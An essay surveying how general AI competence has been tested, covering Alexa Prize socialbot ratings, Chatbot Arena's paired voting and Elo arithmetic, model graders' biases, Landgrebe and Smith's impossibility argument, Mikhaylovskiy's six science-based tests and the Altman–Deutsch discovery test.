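The teams built "socialbots", programs that chat by voice through Amazon's Alexa devices. A customer who said "Alexa, let's chat" reached one of the competing programs without learning which, and could stop at any time. Alexa then asked, "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" and the customer answered with one to five stars. Ram, Gabriel and colleagues explain in *Conversational AI* (2018) that Amazon wanted users to have the best conversation they could, rather than try to unmask the machine with clever questions as in Turing's game.

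Customer ratings helped decide which programs reached the finals, where the judging was stricter. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) describes the 2018 finals. One person talked to the program while three judges listened, and the conversation ended once two of the judges thought it was no longer coherent and engaging. Each judge then rated the conversation from one to five stars.

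The grand prize was a $1 million research grant for the winning team's university. According to Amazon Science, a team had to earn an overall score of at least 4.0 from the judges and keep at least two-thirds of its final conversations coherent and engaging for 20 minutes. No team met both conditions in any of the five contests, so each year's best team received a smaller prize.

The winners' results in the finals come from *Sounding Board* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018), Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020), and two Amazon pages, *2018 Alexa Prize winner is the University of California, Davis* and *Advancing the field of conversational AI with the Alexa Prize*. Amazon's announcement of the 2023 winner did not include a score.

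| Year | Winner | Score out of 5 | Average length (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sounding Board (University of Washington) | 3.17 | 10:22 |
| 2018 | Gunrock (UC Davis) | 3.1 | 9:59 |
| 2020 | Emora (Emory University) | 3.81 | – |
| 2021 | Alquist (Czech Technical University) | 3.28 | 14:14 |
| 2023 | GauchoChat (UC Santa Barbara) | – | – |

These scores are a poor measure of progress from year to year. Gunrock's score was slightly lower than Sounding Board's, but when Amazon let some customers talk to Sounding Board again in 2018, they rated all the new finalists higher than it.

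### Scripts that people liked

Sounding Board was a collection of small programs that its makers called "miniskills". One offered amusing thoughts, another gave facts, and another talked about movies. A master program chose among them. In a sample conversation, the user picks Superman as a topic. The program raises the question of whether Clark Kent's eye doctor knows his secret identity, adds a fact about the actor Henry Cavill, and asks which part of a Superman movie the user liked best. The user names a scene (the speech recognizer garbles a character's name, probably Lois Lane). The program replies "Interesting", lists the directors, and reads out the film's average rating on a movie website.

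This is a more polite version of Goostman's technique. The program asks a question, ignores the answer, and moves on to prepared material, which a friendly user may not mind.

Emora, the 2020 winner, responded more closely to what users said but was also largely handmade. *Emora* (Finch, Finch and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that moved through a map of possible conversation states and filled in sentence templates its makers had written. If the user had mentioned a friend, for example, it could ask "What were you doing with your friend?" It used machine learning mainly to work out what the user meant. It had separate material for pets, travel, school, music and other topics, including twenty popular video games. If a user's favorite game wasn't among the twenty, Emora asked what kind of game it was.

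To develop Emora's small talk, the team first had it spend a month asking people what they had been doing and giving a generic reply whatever they said. The team then ranked the answers by frequency and wrote replies to the most common kinds, such as work, school, errands and chores. Emora did well with replies to what people usually say, whereas Block's imaginary machine needs a reply to everything anyone could say.

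Emora also had a life story as a student who had a dog and loved the outdoors. Users knew they were talking to a program, but they still rated personal conversation higher. An opening about the coronavirus that asked for the user's opinions received an average rating of 3.73, compared with 3.59 for one that gave facts.

With these methods, Emora scored 3.81 in the finals, only 0.19 below the score required for the grand prize. If Amazon had required 3.75, Emora would have scored high enough, even though it could not have written a paragraph on an unfamiliar subject. It might still have failed the 20-minute condition.

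Other teams' experience also suggests that ratings rewarded tricks. Khatri and colleagues report that when the makers of a program called Alana removed its parts one at a time, ratings fell most without the module based on ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot. In 2017 some teams raised their ratings by adding games and quizzes. Amazon twice told them to stop and banned the practice the next year. In its *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* for 2022–23, Amazon still reserved the right to limit strings of jokes or quiz questions.

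Socialbots also steered users toward their strongest subjects, such as movies, and were weaker on fashion. This repeats the problem of Shieber's "cooked demo", except that here the program itself steers the conversation toward what it handles well. Khatri and colleagues add that scripted programs often had nothing interesting to offer repeat users, so one simple improvement would be to have the same judge talk to a program several times.

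Even so, people clearly agreed about which socialbots they enjoyed. Ram and colleagues compared the public's ranking of the 15 socialbots in 2017 with a ranking by more than a thousand Amazon employees and found a correlation of 0.93, although the employees' scores were 20% lower on average. This agreement does not establish construct validity, and enjoyment partly depended on the rater. Fang and colleagues found that extraverted, agreeable and open-minded users gave Sounding Board higher scores.

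The contest also seems to have had no human baseline, even though it would have been easy to let a person reply through the Alexa voice for a few hundred conversations. Without a baseline, nobody knows whether an ordinary stranger would average 4.0 or keep two-thirds of conversations going for 20 minutes, but many people would probably fail.

### Better programs, lower ratings

Language models gradually replaced the scripts. The 2021 winner, Alquist, started each topic with a prepared scenario and then let a model continue without a script. *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg et al., 2023) reports that by 2023 some teams were competitive with no handmade content. They ran the conversation on every topic by giving instructions to large language models, and their programs could discuss a wider range of subjects than earlier ones.

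Their ratings nevertheless fell. *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems*, by Gabriel, Liu and colleagues, reports that the highest seven-day average for any socialbot in the 2020 contest was 3.71. In 2023 the highest was only 3.50. Johnston and colleagues mostly blame rising expectations, since by then the public had tried text chatbots such as ChatGPT. Slow replies also annoyed people, and larger models were slower.

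A broader program can therefore get a lower rating than a narrower one from a few years earlier. This is a serious problem for any fixed pass mark based on satisfaction, because a score of 4.0 in 2023 is not the same achievement as a 4.0 in 2017. Amazon's 2018 method of re-entering a previous winner is a good way to correct for this if the organizers do it every time.

The 2023 socialbot contest appears to have been the last. Amazon has since moved its university competition to other subjects, and the round that began in December 2025 was about software agents. Nobody seems to have tested a current model under the old finals rules, so we don't know whether one could win the million-dollar prize, though a modern voice system would probably do far better than any of the past winners.

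### Paired votes in Chatbot Arena

Researchers launched Chatbot Arena in 2023 and later renamed it LMArena. Its visitors compare models instead of rating them on a fixed scale. A visitor types any message and sees replies from two anonymous models side by side. After one or more exchanges, the visitor votes for the left model, the right model, a tie, or "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site had collected over three million votes by 2025.

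*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses paired comparisons because a crowd of strangers would not apply a common rubric. It is easier to say which of two answers is better than to decide whether one deserves a 3 or a 4.

Arena's design is useful for testing general competence because visitors make new requests, in over a hundred languages, about whatever they need, so developers cannot prepare for a fixed list. Its conversations cover many subjects but are much shorter than the single long conversation the Alexa Prize asked for. They averaged 1.3 turns in the data up to January 2024, so most votes followed a single question and answer.

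To turn votes into a ranking, Chiang and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952. It gives each model a single number for its strength. If models A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, then

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*))

Equal strengths give 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. A computer searches for the set of strengths that makes the actual votes most probable.

Leaderboards usually stretch these numbers to the scale that chess players use for their Elo ratings, where the formula becomes

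*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25. Since 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562, A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 0.562), or about 64%. So even with a lead that looks large on a leaderboard, A loses more than a third of the votes, leaving ties aside. With a 20-point lead, A wins about 53% of them.

### What the ranking leaves out

The formula uses only the differences between strengths, so adding 500 points to every model's score would not change the formula's result. Arena can show that one model is stronger than another, but it has no pass mark or human baseline, and so no likelihood ratio. The organizers could add a baseline by entering people as anonymous contestants, though they would need to type very fast.

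Arena voters apply an absolute standard only when they press the "both are bad" button, and that standard can change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines rising standards among these voters, who often judge the same fixed version of a model for months. Rising standards also lowered the socialbots' ratings. They should affect Arena's ranking less, since a pickier voter is pickier about both answers.

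A bigger problem for measuring general competence is that a single score can hide a serious weakness. Suppose two models are equally good except that one fails every request involving arithmetic, and that such requests are 5% of the total. The weaker model wins half of the other 95%, or 47.5% of all votes, which puts it just 17 points behind. If it is also slightly more pleasant and wins 53% of the votes on everything else, its total is 0.95 × 0.53, or 50.4%, and it ranks above the other model. Separate rankings for mathematics, coding and other subjects would reveal the weakness. A test of generality based on Arena should therefore consider a model's worst category before its average.

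The average also hides differences between voters. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) objects that rankings like Arena's assume everyone wants the same things from a chatbot. A 64% win rate could mean that nearly everyone slightly prefers model A, or that about two-thirds of voters strongly prefer it and the rest strongly dislike it.

### Length, style and selective submission

Voters tend to prefer longer answers and answers with headings, lists and bold type. This is partly reasonable, because a longer answer may contain more information. But a voter who asks about tax law usually can't check the answer, and a confident, neatly organized reply looks expert.

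Arena's operators have responded with "style control". They add terms for differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the exponent in the Bradley–Terry formula. The fit then estimates how style affects votes separately from the models' strengths. This can overcorrect, because it also removes credit when an answer is longer for a good reason. It also can't remove effects that nobody has measured, such as flattery.

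Developers can also raise a score by privately entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best result, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticizes. Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions and each receives 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. The standard deviation of each win rate is 0.5/√1000, or 1.6 percentage points, which is about 11 points on the leaderboard. The highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations too high, so the company gains about 17 points by chance, as many as the model in the earlier example lost by failing at all arithmetic.

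Luck affects a published model's score less as the model collects more votes. But if the ten versions differ in style, the company has also picked the one voters like most, and that advantage lasts. Repeated private testing lets developers train for the judges' preferences, much as the Emora team did when it ranked its users' favorite answers.

### Experts and machines as graders

Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. This suggests that the voters took care, but the agreement probably depends on the task. In fiction, experts and general readers can reach opposite verdicts, as the comparison of human and AI passages showed. Using expert raters also wouldn't fix the other weaknesses. If an expert and a visitor both prefer the same answer about French cooking, that doesn't show whether the model can plan a bridge.

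Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers increasingly use models to grade answers. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an early example, MT-Bench, which uses models such as GPT-4 to judge answers to a fixed set of open-ended questions and so approximate human preferences.

How well this works depends on what the grader has to judge. The AI judge of answers about film clips did about as well as a human expert, but it had a reference answer to compare with. Free conversation gives a grader no such help. In 2018 Amazon trained software to evaluate socialbots' replies, and Khatri and colleagues report its accuracy:

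- It identified incorrect replies very well, with an accuracy of 93%. Since 44% of the replies were incorrect, a program that always answered "not incorrect" would have scored 56%.
- It judged whether a reply was interesting with an accuracy of 83%. This sounds almost as good, but people found only 16% of replies interesting, so a program that always answered "boring" would have scored 84%.

Modern graders are far more capable, but an agreement rate still means little unless we know how often a grader that ignored the conversations would agree.

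Model graders also have biases. They tend to favor the answer they read first, the longer answer, and answers written by themselves or a closely related model. Researchers can deal with the order bias by grading each pair in both orders, and with the bias toward a model's own answers by using a grader from a different company. The preference for length is harder to remove, and human voters share it. Developers can also consult a model grader millions of times during training, and any weakness in the grader will then end up in the system it is supposed to test.

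### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

All of these contests rest on the assumption that a machine could in principle hold a good open conversation. Landgrebe and Smith (2019) rejected this assumption in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*. They argued that no mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue, so no computer program can implement one. Since AGI requires the ability to hold such dialogues, they concluded that it is impossible. They allowed that machines might manage conversation in highly restricted settings.

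Landgrebe and Smith gave three reasons why training could never produce such a machine. The first is that dialogue lacks what mathematicians call the Markov property. Snakes and ladders has this property because what happens next depends only on the square a player is on, not on how the player got there. In a conversation, a remark from an hour ago may suddenly matter. They held that dialogue, like the climate, depends on its history in this way and that no known type of mathematical model fits it.

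This objection has fared badly. A language model calculates the probability of the next word from the whole conversation so far, up to a generous limit, so it can use earlier remarks. The comparison with the climate also sets the wrong goal. A good conversation partner only has to say something sensible, and there are usually many sensible things to say. It doesn't have to predict exactly what a person will say next, which nobody can do.

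The second reason is that human conversation varies endlessly, so there could never be enough examples to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith were thinking of training on inputs that people had paired with correct outputs, as when users mark emails as spam. Language models train mostly by predicting the next word of ordinary text. The text itself supplies the correct answer, so they can learn from far more material. Conversation does vary endlessly, and Shieber's calculation rules out storing a reply to everything. Since chatbots still routinely give sensible replies in long conversations, they must be generalizing from the examples they have seen. The objection remains relevant only as a warning that they may do worse on subjects far from their training data.

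Landgrebe and Smith's third reason is the strongest. They argued that much of what people mean is implicit, and that nobody can fully recover it from the words alone. A tone of voice, a raised eyebrow or something that happened at breakfast can change the meaning of "fine". Models have learned to infer a lot that a text leaves unsaid, including what "it" refers to and why a character lies. Yet the best model in the test on whole Hollywood films scored well below people and relied heavily on the dialogue. That model is no longer the best available, and it looks as if engineers can reduce the gap by giving systems sound, vision and better memory, so the gap isn't evidence of a mathematical barrier.

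In 2019, Landgrebe and Smith could fairly write that no machine came close to human dialogue. Since then, judges in short imitation games have picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. Dialogue "in its full generality", which Landgrebe and Smith could say they meant, is too strict a standard to be useful, because no finite set of conversations can show that a machine or a person has mastered every possible one.

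Elsewhere they suggest a more practical standard. The machine should be able to discuss an open-ended variety of topics without the person having to make a special effort because it is a machine. Current chatbots come close to this in short text conversations. They are probably further from it over weeks or months, when users may have to repeat things that a friend would remember.

The premise that AGI requires dialogue is more plausible than the separate claim that machines can't manage it. Landgrebe and Smith point out that even a robot that moves furniture has to understand a shouted warning. This shows that a *useful* general system needs to understand language, though perhaps not that every general intelligence does. Even if they are right that AGI requires dialogue, a system that can converse may still lack much else, such as a lasting memory.

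## Explaining a phenomenon and posing a new problem: Mikhaylovskiy's six tests

Voters on Chatbot Arena usually can't check an answer about tax law, but a judge can often compare a scientific answer with a measurement. In *How Do You Test the Strength of AI?*, Nikolay Mikhaylovskiy of Tomsk State University in Russia proposed six tests built around scientific work. The paper appeared in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Panov and colleagues, 2020).

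Mikhaylovskiy considers science and art the two summits of human intelligence. Scientists build models that leave out irrelevant detail and work only within limits, and then look for those limits. He argues that company founders do much the same when they guess what customers will pay for and test the guess. A machine with humanlike intelligence should therefore be able to build such models, and he thought existing tests for AI didn't check this.

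### The six tests

Mikhaylovskiy lists the tests in what he considers rising order of complexity:

1. **Explanation.** Given a scientific theory and an observed phenomenon, the system explains the phenomenon and calculates its size. His example is to find the minimum speed at which a basilisk lizard can run across water.
2. **Problem-setting.** Given only a theory and general knowledge, the system makes up a problem of that kind. It has to find a situation in which the theory gives an interesting answer, and work out which facts a solver would need.
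3. **Refutation.** Given rival explanations of the same facts, the system designs an experiment to decide between them. It can no longer assume that the theory it has been handed is correct.
4. **New phenomenon prediction.** The system uses a theory to predict something that nobody knew about.
5. **Business creation.** The system creates a successful startup, so it has to persuade customers and act on its conclusions as well as reach them.
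6. **Theory creation.** The system produces a theory that meaningfully improves on the existing ones in some scientific field. In the first four tests, people supply the theory.

The fourth test has a famous precedent, which Mikhaylovskiy quotes from a Russian philosopher of science. When Augustin Fresnel presented his wave theory of light in 1819, Siméon Poisson pointed out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. Fresnel and François Arago looked for the spot and found it.

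Each test is only a sentence or two long and has no scoring rule. A judge could run the first four in conversation, but the other two, starting a company and improving a science, take far longer than any interview.

### One pendulum, three tests

A pendulum is enough to show what the first three tests require. For small swings, the time *T* for one full swing depends on the pendulum's length *L* and the strength of gravity *g*:

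*T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*)

For the explanation test, the judge might say that a clock with a brass pendulum runs slow in summer, and ask why, and by how much if the room is 10 °C warmer. A passing answer would go like this:

- Brass lengthens by about 19 millionths per degree, so the pendulum becomes 190 millionths longer.
- Because *T* depends on the square root of *L*, each swing takes about half of that, or 95 millionths, longer.
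- A day has 86,400 seconds, so the clock loses about 8 seconds a day.

A system that fails might still write fluently. It might correctly explain that brass expands in the heat and that longer pendulums swing more slowly, mention that clockmakers struggled with this for centuries, and then conclude that the clock loses about five minutes a day, which is more than 30 times the correct figure.

For the problem-setting test, the system could ask how much time the clock would gain or lose each day if it were moved from sea level to a village at 2,000 meters, where it is 10 °C colder, ignoring the mountain's own gravity. This is a decent problem because two effects compete. Weaker gravity slows the clock by 27 seconds a day and the cold speeds it up by 8, so it loses about 19. A system could instead ask how a brass clock would behave in the thin, cold air of a mountain village. That sounds just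 as good, but it has no numerical answer because the height and temperature are missing.

The refutation test needs a rival theory. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) includes one in a set of altered physical laws for testing AI. Normally a pendulum's acceleration is −ω² sin θ, where θ is its angle from the vertical and ω² is *g*/*L*. In the altered version it is −ω² sin θ (1 + 0.4|θ|), so the pull back toward the middle is stronger at wide angles. With θ in radians and no air resistance, the two laws give these times for ten full swings of a one-meter pendulum:

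| Release angle | Normal law | Altered law |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 20.1 seconds | 19.8 seconds |
| 60° | 21.5 seconds | 18.5 seconds |

A good answer would therefore be to release the pendulum from 60° and time ten swings. The laws' predictions differ by three seconds, which anyone with a stopwatch could detect, whereas at 5° a delay in pressing the button could hide the difference.

A fluent answer that fails the test might propose swinging three bobs of different weights, thirty times each, with an electronic timer and a statistical test. Changing the bob's weight can't help decide between the two laws because neither contains it, even though this proposal sounds more rigorous than the good answer.

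### Thórisson and Bieger's four kinds of evidence

A system that explains the slow clock perfectly might have memorized the explanation. Bieger and Thórisson (2017), in *Evaluating Understanding*, propose testing understanding in four ways. They define understanding as having an accurate model of how the parts of a phenomenon affect one another and the world around them. Their own examples are electronic circuits, but the tests apply equally well to the clock:

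- **Prediction.** After a cold night the clock has gained 4 seconds in a day. How much colder did the room get? (About 5 °C.) Bieger and Thórisson count working backward from an effect to its cause as prediction too.
- **Goal achievement.** The system has to keep the clock accurate in the warmer room. It could do this by shortening a one-meter pendulum by 0.19 millimeters.
- **Explanation.** The system has to pick out the causes that matter, at the level of detail the judge wants. If a lamp needs two switches on and the first has been on all day, a good explanation of why it just lit up will mention the second.
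- **Re-creation.** The system has to build the phenomenon, or something that behaves in a required way, from given parts. With steel and brass rods, it might design a pendulum that stays the same length in any weather. Steel expands by only about 12 millionths per degree, so 2.7 meters of steel pointing down and 1.7 meters of brass pointing back up cancel out.

Bieger and Thórisson want to use all four tests because a system could pass some of them without understanding. Correlations are often enough for prediction, and a memorized routine can achieve a goal if the task never changes. They think a system without understanding is unlikely to pass every test. A single failure is also hard to interpret, since a system might have an accurate model but be bad at reasoning backward or at putting its model into words.

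Their list includes using a theory to get a practical result, which is missing from the easier half of Mikhaylovskiy's list. Mikhaylovskiy's list adds choosing between rival theories. A judge with an hour could combine the two lists.

Bieger and Thórisson consider the ability to *acquire* understanding more important for general AI than understanding any particular thing. They suggest testing a system before and after it has had a chance to learn about a phenomenon. A judge could do something similar in a long interview by teaching the system a new card game.

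### Checking numbers and judging explanations

The judge can check "8 seconds a day" with a calculator and test an experiment by running it, at least in a simulation. In *PhysMent* (2026), for example, models choose what to measure in a simulated physical scene and the simulator verifies their answers. The clarity or depth of an explanation is harder to score. *FrontierScience* (2026) limits disagreement by requiring independent rubric items with specific conditions, such as writing down a particular equation, and by keeping human and model grades within half a point of each other.

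A correct prediction doesn't prove that a system has found the right law. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* that a quadratic formula can reproduce a straight line if its quadratic term is zero. They therefore checked separately whether systems had found the exact form of a law. On one set of problems, a rival AI system often chose formulas broad enough to include the true law but never found the law itself.

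*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) requires both good predictions and a good explanation. AI agents do experiments in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion, then submit a written explanation and a program that predicts how particles move. An agent passes if the squared error of its predictions is under a tenth of the natural variation in the particles' paths and an AI judge, using a human-written rubric, scores its explanation at least 0.9 out of 1. The rubric covers what the agent says about the world, not whether it describes its own reasoning accurately.

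An AI judge can score a well-argued plan too highly. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) had two models score how well AI agents designed chemistry experiments and predicted their results. For predictions, the AI judges' rankings of the agents correlated with those of two human experts at 0.86 and 0.92. For experimental design, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.58, and the 0.58 correlation was too uncertain to rule out zero. When the researchers told nine agents to reason step by step, all nine got higher average scores for their predictions, but none became clearly better at finding the right answer.

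### Explanations that ignore the evidence

AI systems answer questions about established science very well. Wiemann and colleagues note that the best models score over 90% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score 65–74%. Any leading chatbot could probably pass Mikhaylovskiy's explanation test, which asks it to explain a familiar phenomenon using a given theory.

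But the systems may be recalling the answers. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes tasks in which AI agents had to draw conclusions from biological data. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude models averaged 95% accuracy by the usual measure. When the researchers also required the answers to follow changes in the evidence, the figure fell to 41%. The agents often repeated the original answer, and AI judges kept rewarding it. When the researchers hid the gene names, agents responded more to reversed evidence, which suggests that prior knowledge had been overriding the data.

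*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in eight scientific fields. According to Wiemann and colleagues' summary, agents ignored evidence in 68% of the reasoning records and revised a belief because it had been refuted in only 26%.

A judge can make recall less useful by supplying an altered theory. For instance, the judge could give the system the altered pendulum law and ask how long a swing from 60° takes. Under that law the answer is 1.85 seconds, but a system that relies on the textbook law will give 2.15 seconds.

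### Are the problems any good?

Problem-setting has been tested less, and mostly with school-style exercises or research questions. *Agentic Retrieval and Reinforcement Learned Equation Chains* (2026) describes a system that writes physics word problems. Human raters found its problems harder than those of several other models but slightly less often solvable, even though software had checked the equations. Some of the problems marked unsolvable did have solutions, but the raters couldn't find them. The comparison included small or old models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it shows little about what a leading model could do in December 2026.

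*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) reports a more demanding experiment on research questions. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read influential papers, identified gaps and posed five questions each time. An AI judge then compared the best of the five with the question that human researchers had pursued. On a scale from 0 to 4, every model averaged between 1 and 2. This measure is harsh because a model gets a low score for an excellent question that the researchers didn't choose.

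Mikhaylovskiy's test doesn't require novelty, but a judge who wants it could measure it with the five-point scale in *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026). A problem that others have already posed and largely solved gets 1, a routine extension gets 2, and a problem that opens a new area of research gets 5. The mountain clock would get 1 or 2.

Judges who use a chatbot to check whether a problem is new should ask it that question directly. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested models on 40 questions from newly accepted papers. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Building each answer from the model's direct judgment and separate checks of the cited papers raised that 8% to 95%.

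### Designing the deciding experiment

Kuroki and colleagues' experiment is very close to the refutation test. Each of ten AI agents had to work out which of 20 possible mechanisms was driving a simulated chemical reaction. The agent chose the starting amounts of the ingredients, saw noisy results and a measure of how well each mechanism fitted them, then chose again, for up to five rounds. The experiment used 200 reactions in total.

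Three agents (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) beat both simpler methods that the researchers tried. One method spread its experiments evenly over the possible conditions, and the other adapted to the results without considering the mechanisms. Weaker agents usually recognized which mechanisms were still plausible but had trouble using this to design a useful experiment.

Two agents listed the same plausible mechanisms for a reaction, but one proposed a better test to distinguish them. It suggested limiting the starting material, because one mechanism would then slow down or stall while two others would keep going. The other agent suggested adding some of the finished product. Like changing the weight of the pendulum's bob, this had little to do with the difference the agent was trying to test, and its predictions were vague.

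However, a narrow program did better than all ten agents. It simulated every mechanism under many possible conditions and picked the experiment with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. The program had tools that the agents lacked, so the comparison wasn't equal, but the result shows that a system can be excellent at choosing between rival mechanisms on a fixed list and unable to do anything else.

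### Predictions, companies and theories

For the fourth test, the closest results come from mathematics. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard theory of fluid flow. The proof shows that a solution can "blow up", or stop being smooth, after a finite time, even when the outside force acting on the fluid is smooth. Like Poisson's bright spot, this is a surprising consequence of a known theory. But nobody can look for it in a tank of water, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous and real water consists of molecules.

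The business test is much harder to run under controlled conditions, and it is unclear how well AI does on it. Success takes years, depends on luck, and may owe more to the people who help than to the system. As in a long expert interview, failure would be very weak evidence that a system is not general. If, hypothetically, 10% of general systems and 1% of narrow ones would create a successful startup, an observer who gave a system a 20% chance of being general would lower that only to about 19% after a failure.

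Mathematical proofs don't settle whether a system passes the theory test either, because they usually answer questions within an existing theory. *OpenProblemBench* collects 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, and solving one could be a major achievement without producing a better theory.

The 22 worlds in *DiscoverPhysics* test theory creation on a small scale, with features such as invisible particles and forces that change over time. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 11 models, passed 26% of the worlds in an average attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 22% and 36%. GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions, while Claude's explanations scored slightly higher (0.61 against 0.59), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did worst when the world had a hidden structure, such as an extra dimension. Newer models may well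 do better, but even a perfect score would not pass Mikhaylovskiy's sixth test, which requires improving on what human scientists have achieved.

### Does success in one science carry over?

The same model can be excellent in one field and poor in another. Yuh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a list of 12 candidate laws, one of them correct, and 20 observations chosen at random. They compared its choices with those of a numerical program that fitted each law to the data and picked the one with the strongest statistical support. The table shows how often each chose the correct law:

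| Problems | Claude Opus 5.5 | Numerical program |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme reactions | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| Ecology and statistics | 18.5% | 63.0% |
| Forces and motion | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| Altered physical laws | 90.0% | 78.6% |
| All | 79.3% | 84.8% |

A judge who tested only enzyme reactions would have formed far too high an opinion of the model's ability to choose between theories.

Developers can also train a model for one field. *SciDesignBench* (2026) has 520 design tasks from 14 fields, and its creators trained a small model using feedback from the simulators that grade the tasks. The model's score on fitting drug molecules to their targets rose from 42% to 59%. The leading models also ranked differently when creating a design from scratch than when improving one, so even "good at scientific design" may be too broad a description.

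McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, objects to single-task tests in general, but a judge can make this less of a problem for the refutation test by choosing several fields without warning. Suppose a general system has an 80% chance of passing in any field, while a chemistry specialist has an 80% chance in chemistry and 10% in other fields. A pass in chemistry alone has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence of general competence. If the judge adds two unrelated fields and the results are independent, the general system has a 51% chance of passing all three and the specialist has a 0.8% chance, which gives a likelihood ratio of 64.

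The fields have to be truly unlike each other, because a program good at fitting equations might handle chemistry, ecology and mechanics equally well. At least one question should involve hardly any mathematics. For example, an archaeologist could ask what to dig for to find out whether a village burned down by accident or in a raid.

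## Telling the story of a discovery: the Altman–Deutsch test

To pass Mikhaylovskiy's hardest test, a system must produce a better scientific theory, but it doesn't have to explain how it found one. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, combined the discovery with the explanation on September 24, 2025, in a conversation at an event in Berlin with the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing. Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity. Physicists describe gravity with general relativity and the other forces with quantum theory, and they have no accepted theory that covers both.

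Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes the rest of the question, in which the model could "tell you its story of how it did it", including why it had decided to work on that problem, but the result "still just looked like a language model output". Altman asked whether this would convince Deutsch. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes."

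Deutsch had written in 2012 that research on AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and had complained that people now thought of an AGI as a smarter kind of chatbot. In Berlin he conceded that a descendant of today's chatbots could qualify as an AGI if it had made the discovery and could say how.

Neither man proposed a scoring rule, and Altman stipulated that the model "really did solve it". Confirming a theory of quantum gravity could take decades, because quantum effects on gravity should become obvious only at energies about 10^15 times higher than the largest particle collider reaches. Physicists might have a theory and no way to test it. Mathematics is a better place to look for evidence now, because a computer can check a proof within days.

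### People as makers of explanations

Deutsch's answer makes more sense alongside his general view of intelligence. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argues that one ability, creating new explanations, separates people from apes and from all existing software. An explanation here is an account of why something is so, such as why apples fall or why there are infinitely many primes.

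He takes his account of how people do this from the philosopher Karl Popper. Someone notices a problem, guesses at an explanation, looks for faults in the guess, and guesses again. Observations can expose a bad guess but can't supply a good one. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, applies this even to imitation. A child who watches an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood and fill it with dry kindling has to guess what the adult is trying to do. Deutsch says that adjusting the probabilities of existing guesses as evidence comes in isn't enough, because somebody has to come up with the guesses first.

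On this view, a system's general competence follows from one ability, which is to notice what it doesn't understand and work out an explanation. A system with this ability isn't limited to the tasks its builders had in mind. Asking for a new explanation also protects against contamination much better than asking about a phenomenon physicists already understand, because training data can't contain a theory that nobody has thought of.

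The weak step is inferring from a single explanation that a machine can explain anything. Deutsch thinks that all thinking entities must create explanatory knowledge in fundamentally the same way, so a machine that can create any has the same ability as people. If he is wrong, and different subjects need different abilities, a machine could create explanations in physics but be hopeless at explaining why a friend is upset.

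### Why Deutsch rejects ordinary tests

A programmer can test sorting software by giving it a jumbled list and checking that the output is in order. But Deutsch says an AGI has "no fixed, testable criterion" for a successful output. A chess program has to look for winning moves, and he argues that engineers improved such programs by increasingly restricting their search to promising lines of play. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also choose an interesting move over a winning one, invent a new game, or refuse to play. A tester who marked those responses wrong would penalize what makes the system general.

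He makes the point with a joke about schools that teach disobedience, hold an exam at the end of term, and presumably give extra credit to pupils who don't turn up. He is also wary of Turing's game. It needs a judge who can think, so it can't be automated, and there is no reason to expect that the longer a program keeps a judge unsure, the closer it is to being a person.

Deutsch later commented on Altman's proposal in a statement included in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He asked how we know that people are general intelligences, and answered, "By telling their story." He said that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, whereas a machine that turns prompts into output is given its motivation.

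Deutsch can consistently reject other tests and accept Altman's because he mainly objects to testing during development, where engineers define an objective and train the program to meet it. He thinks this would cripple an AGI in the same way that constant rewards and punishments cripple creative thought in people. Altman's question is about recognizing a finished system from what it has done, and Deutsch shares Turing's expectation that we will know an AGI when we see one.

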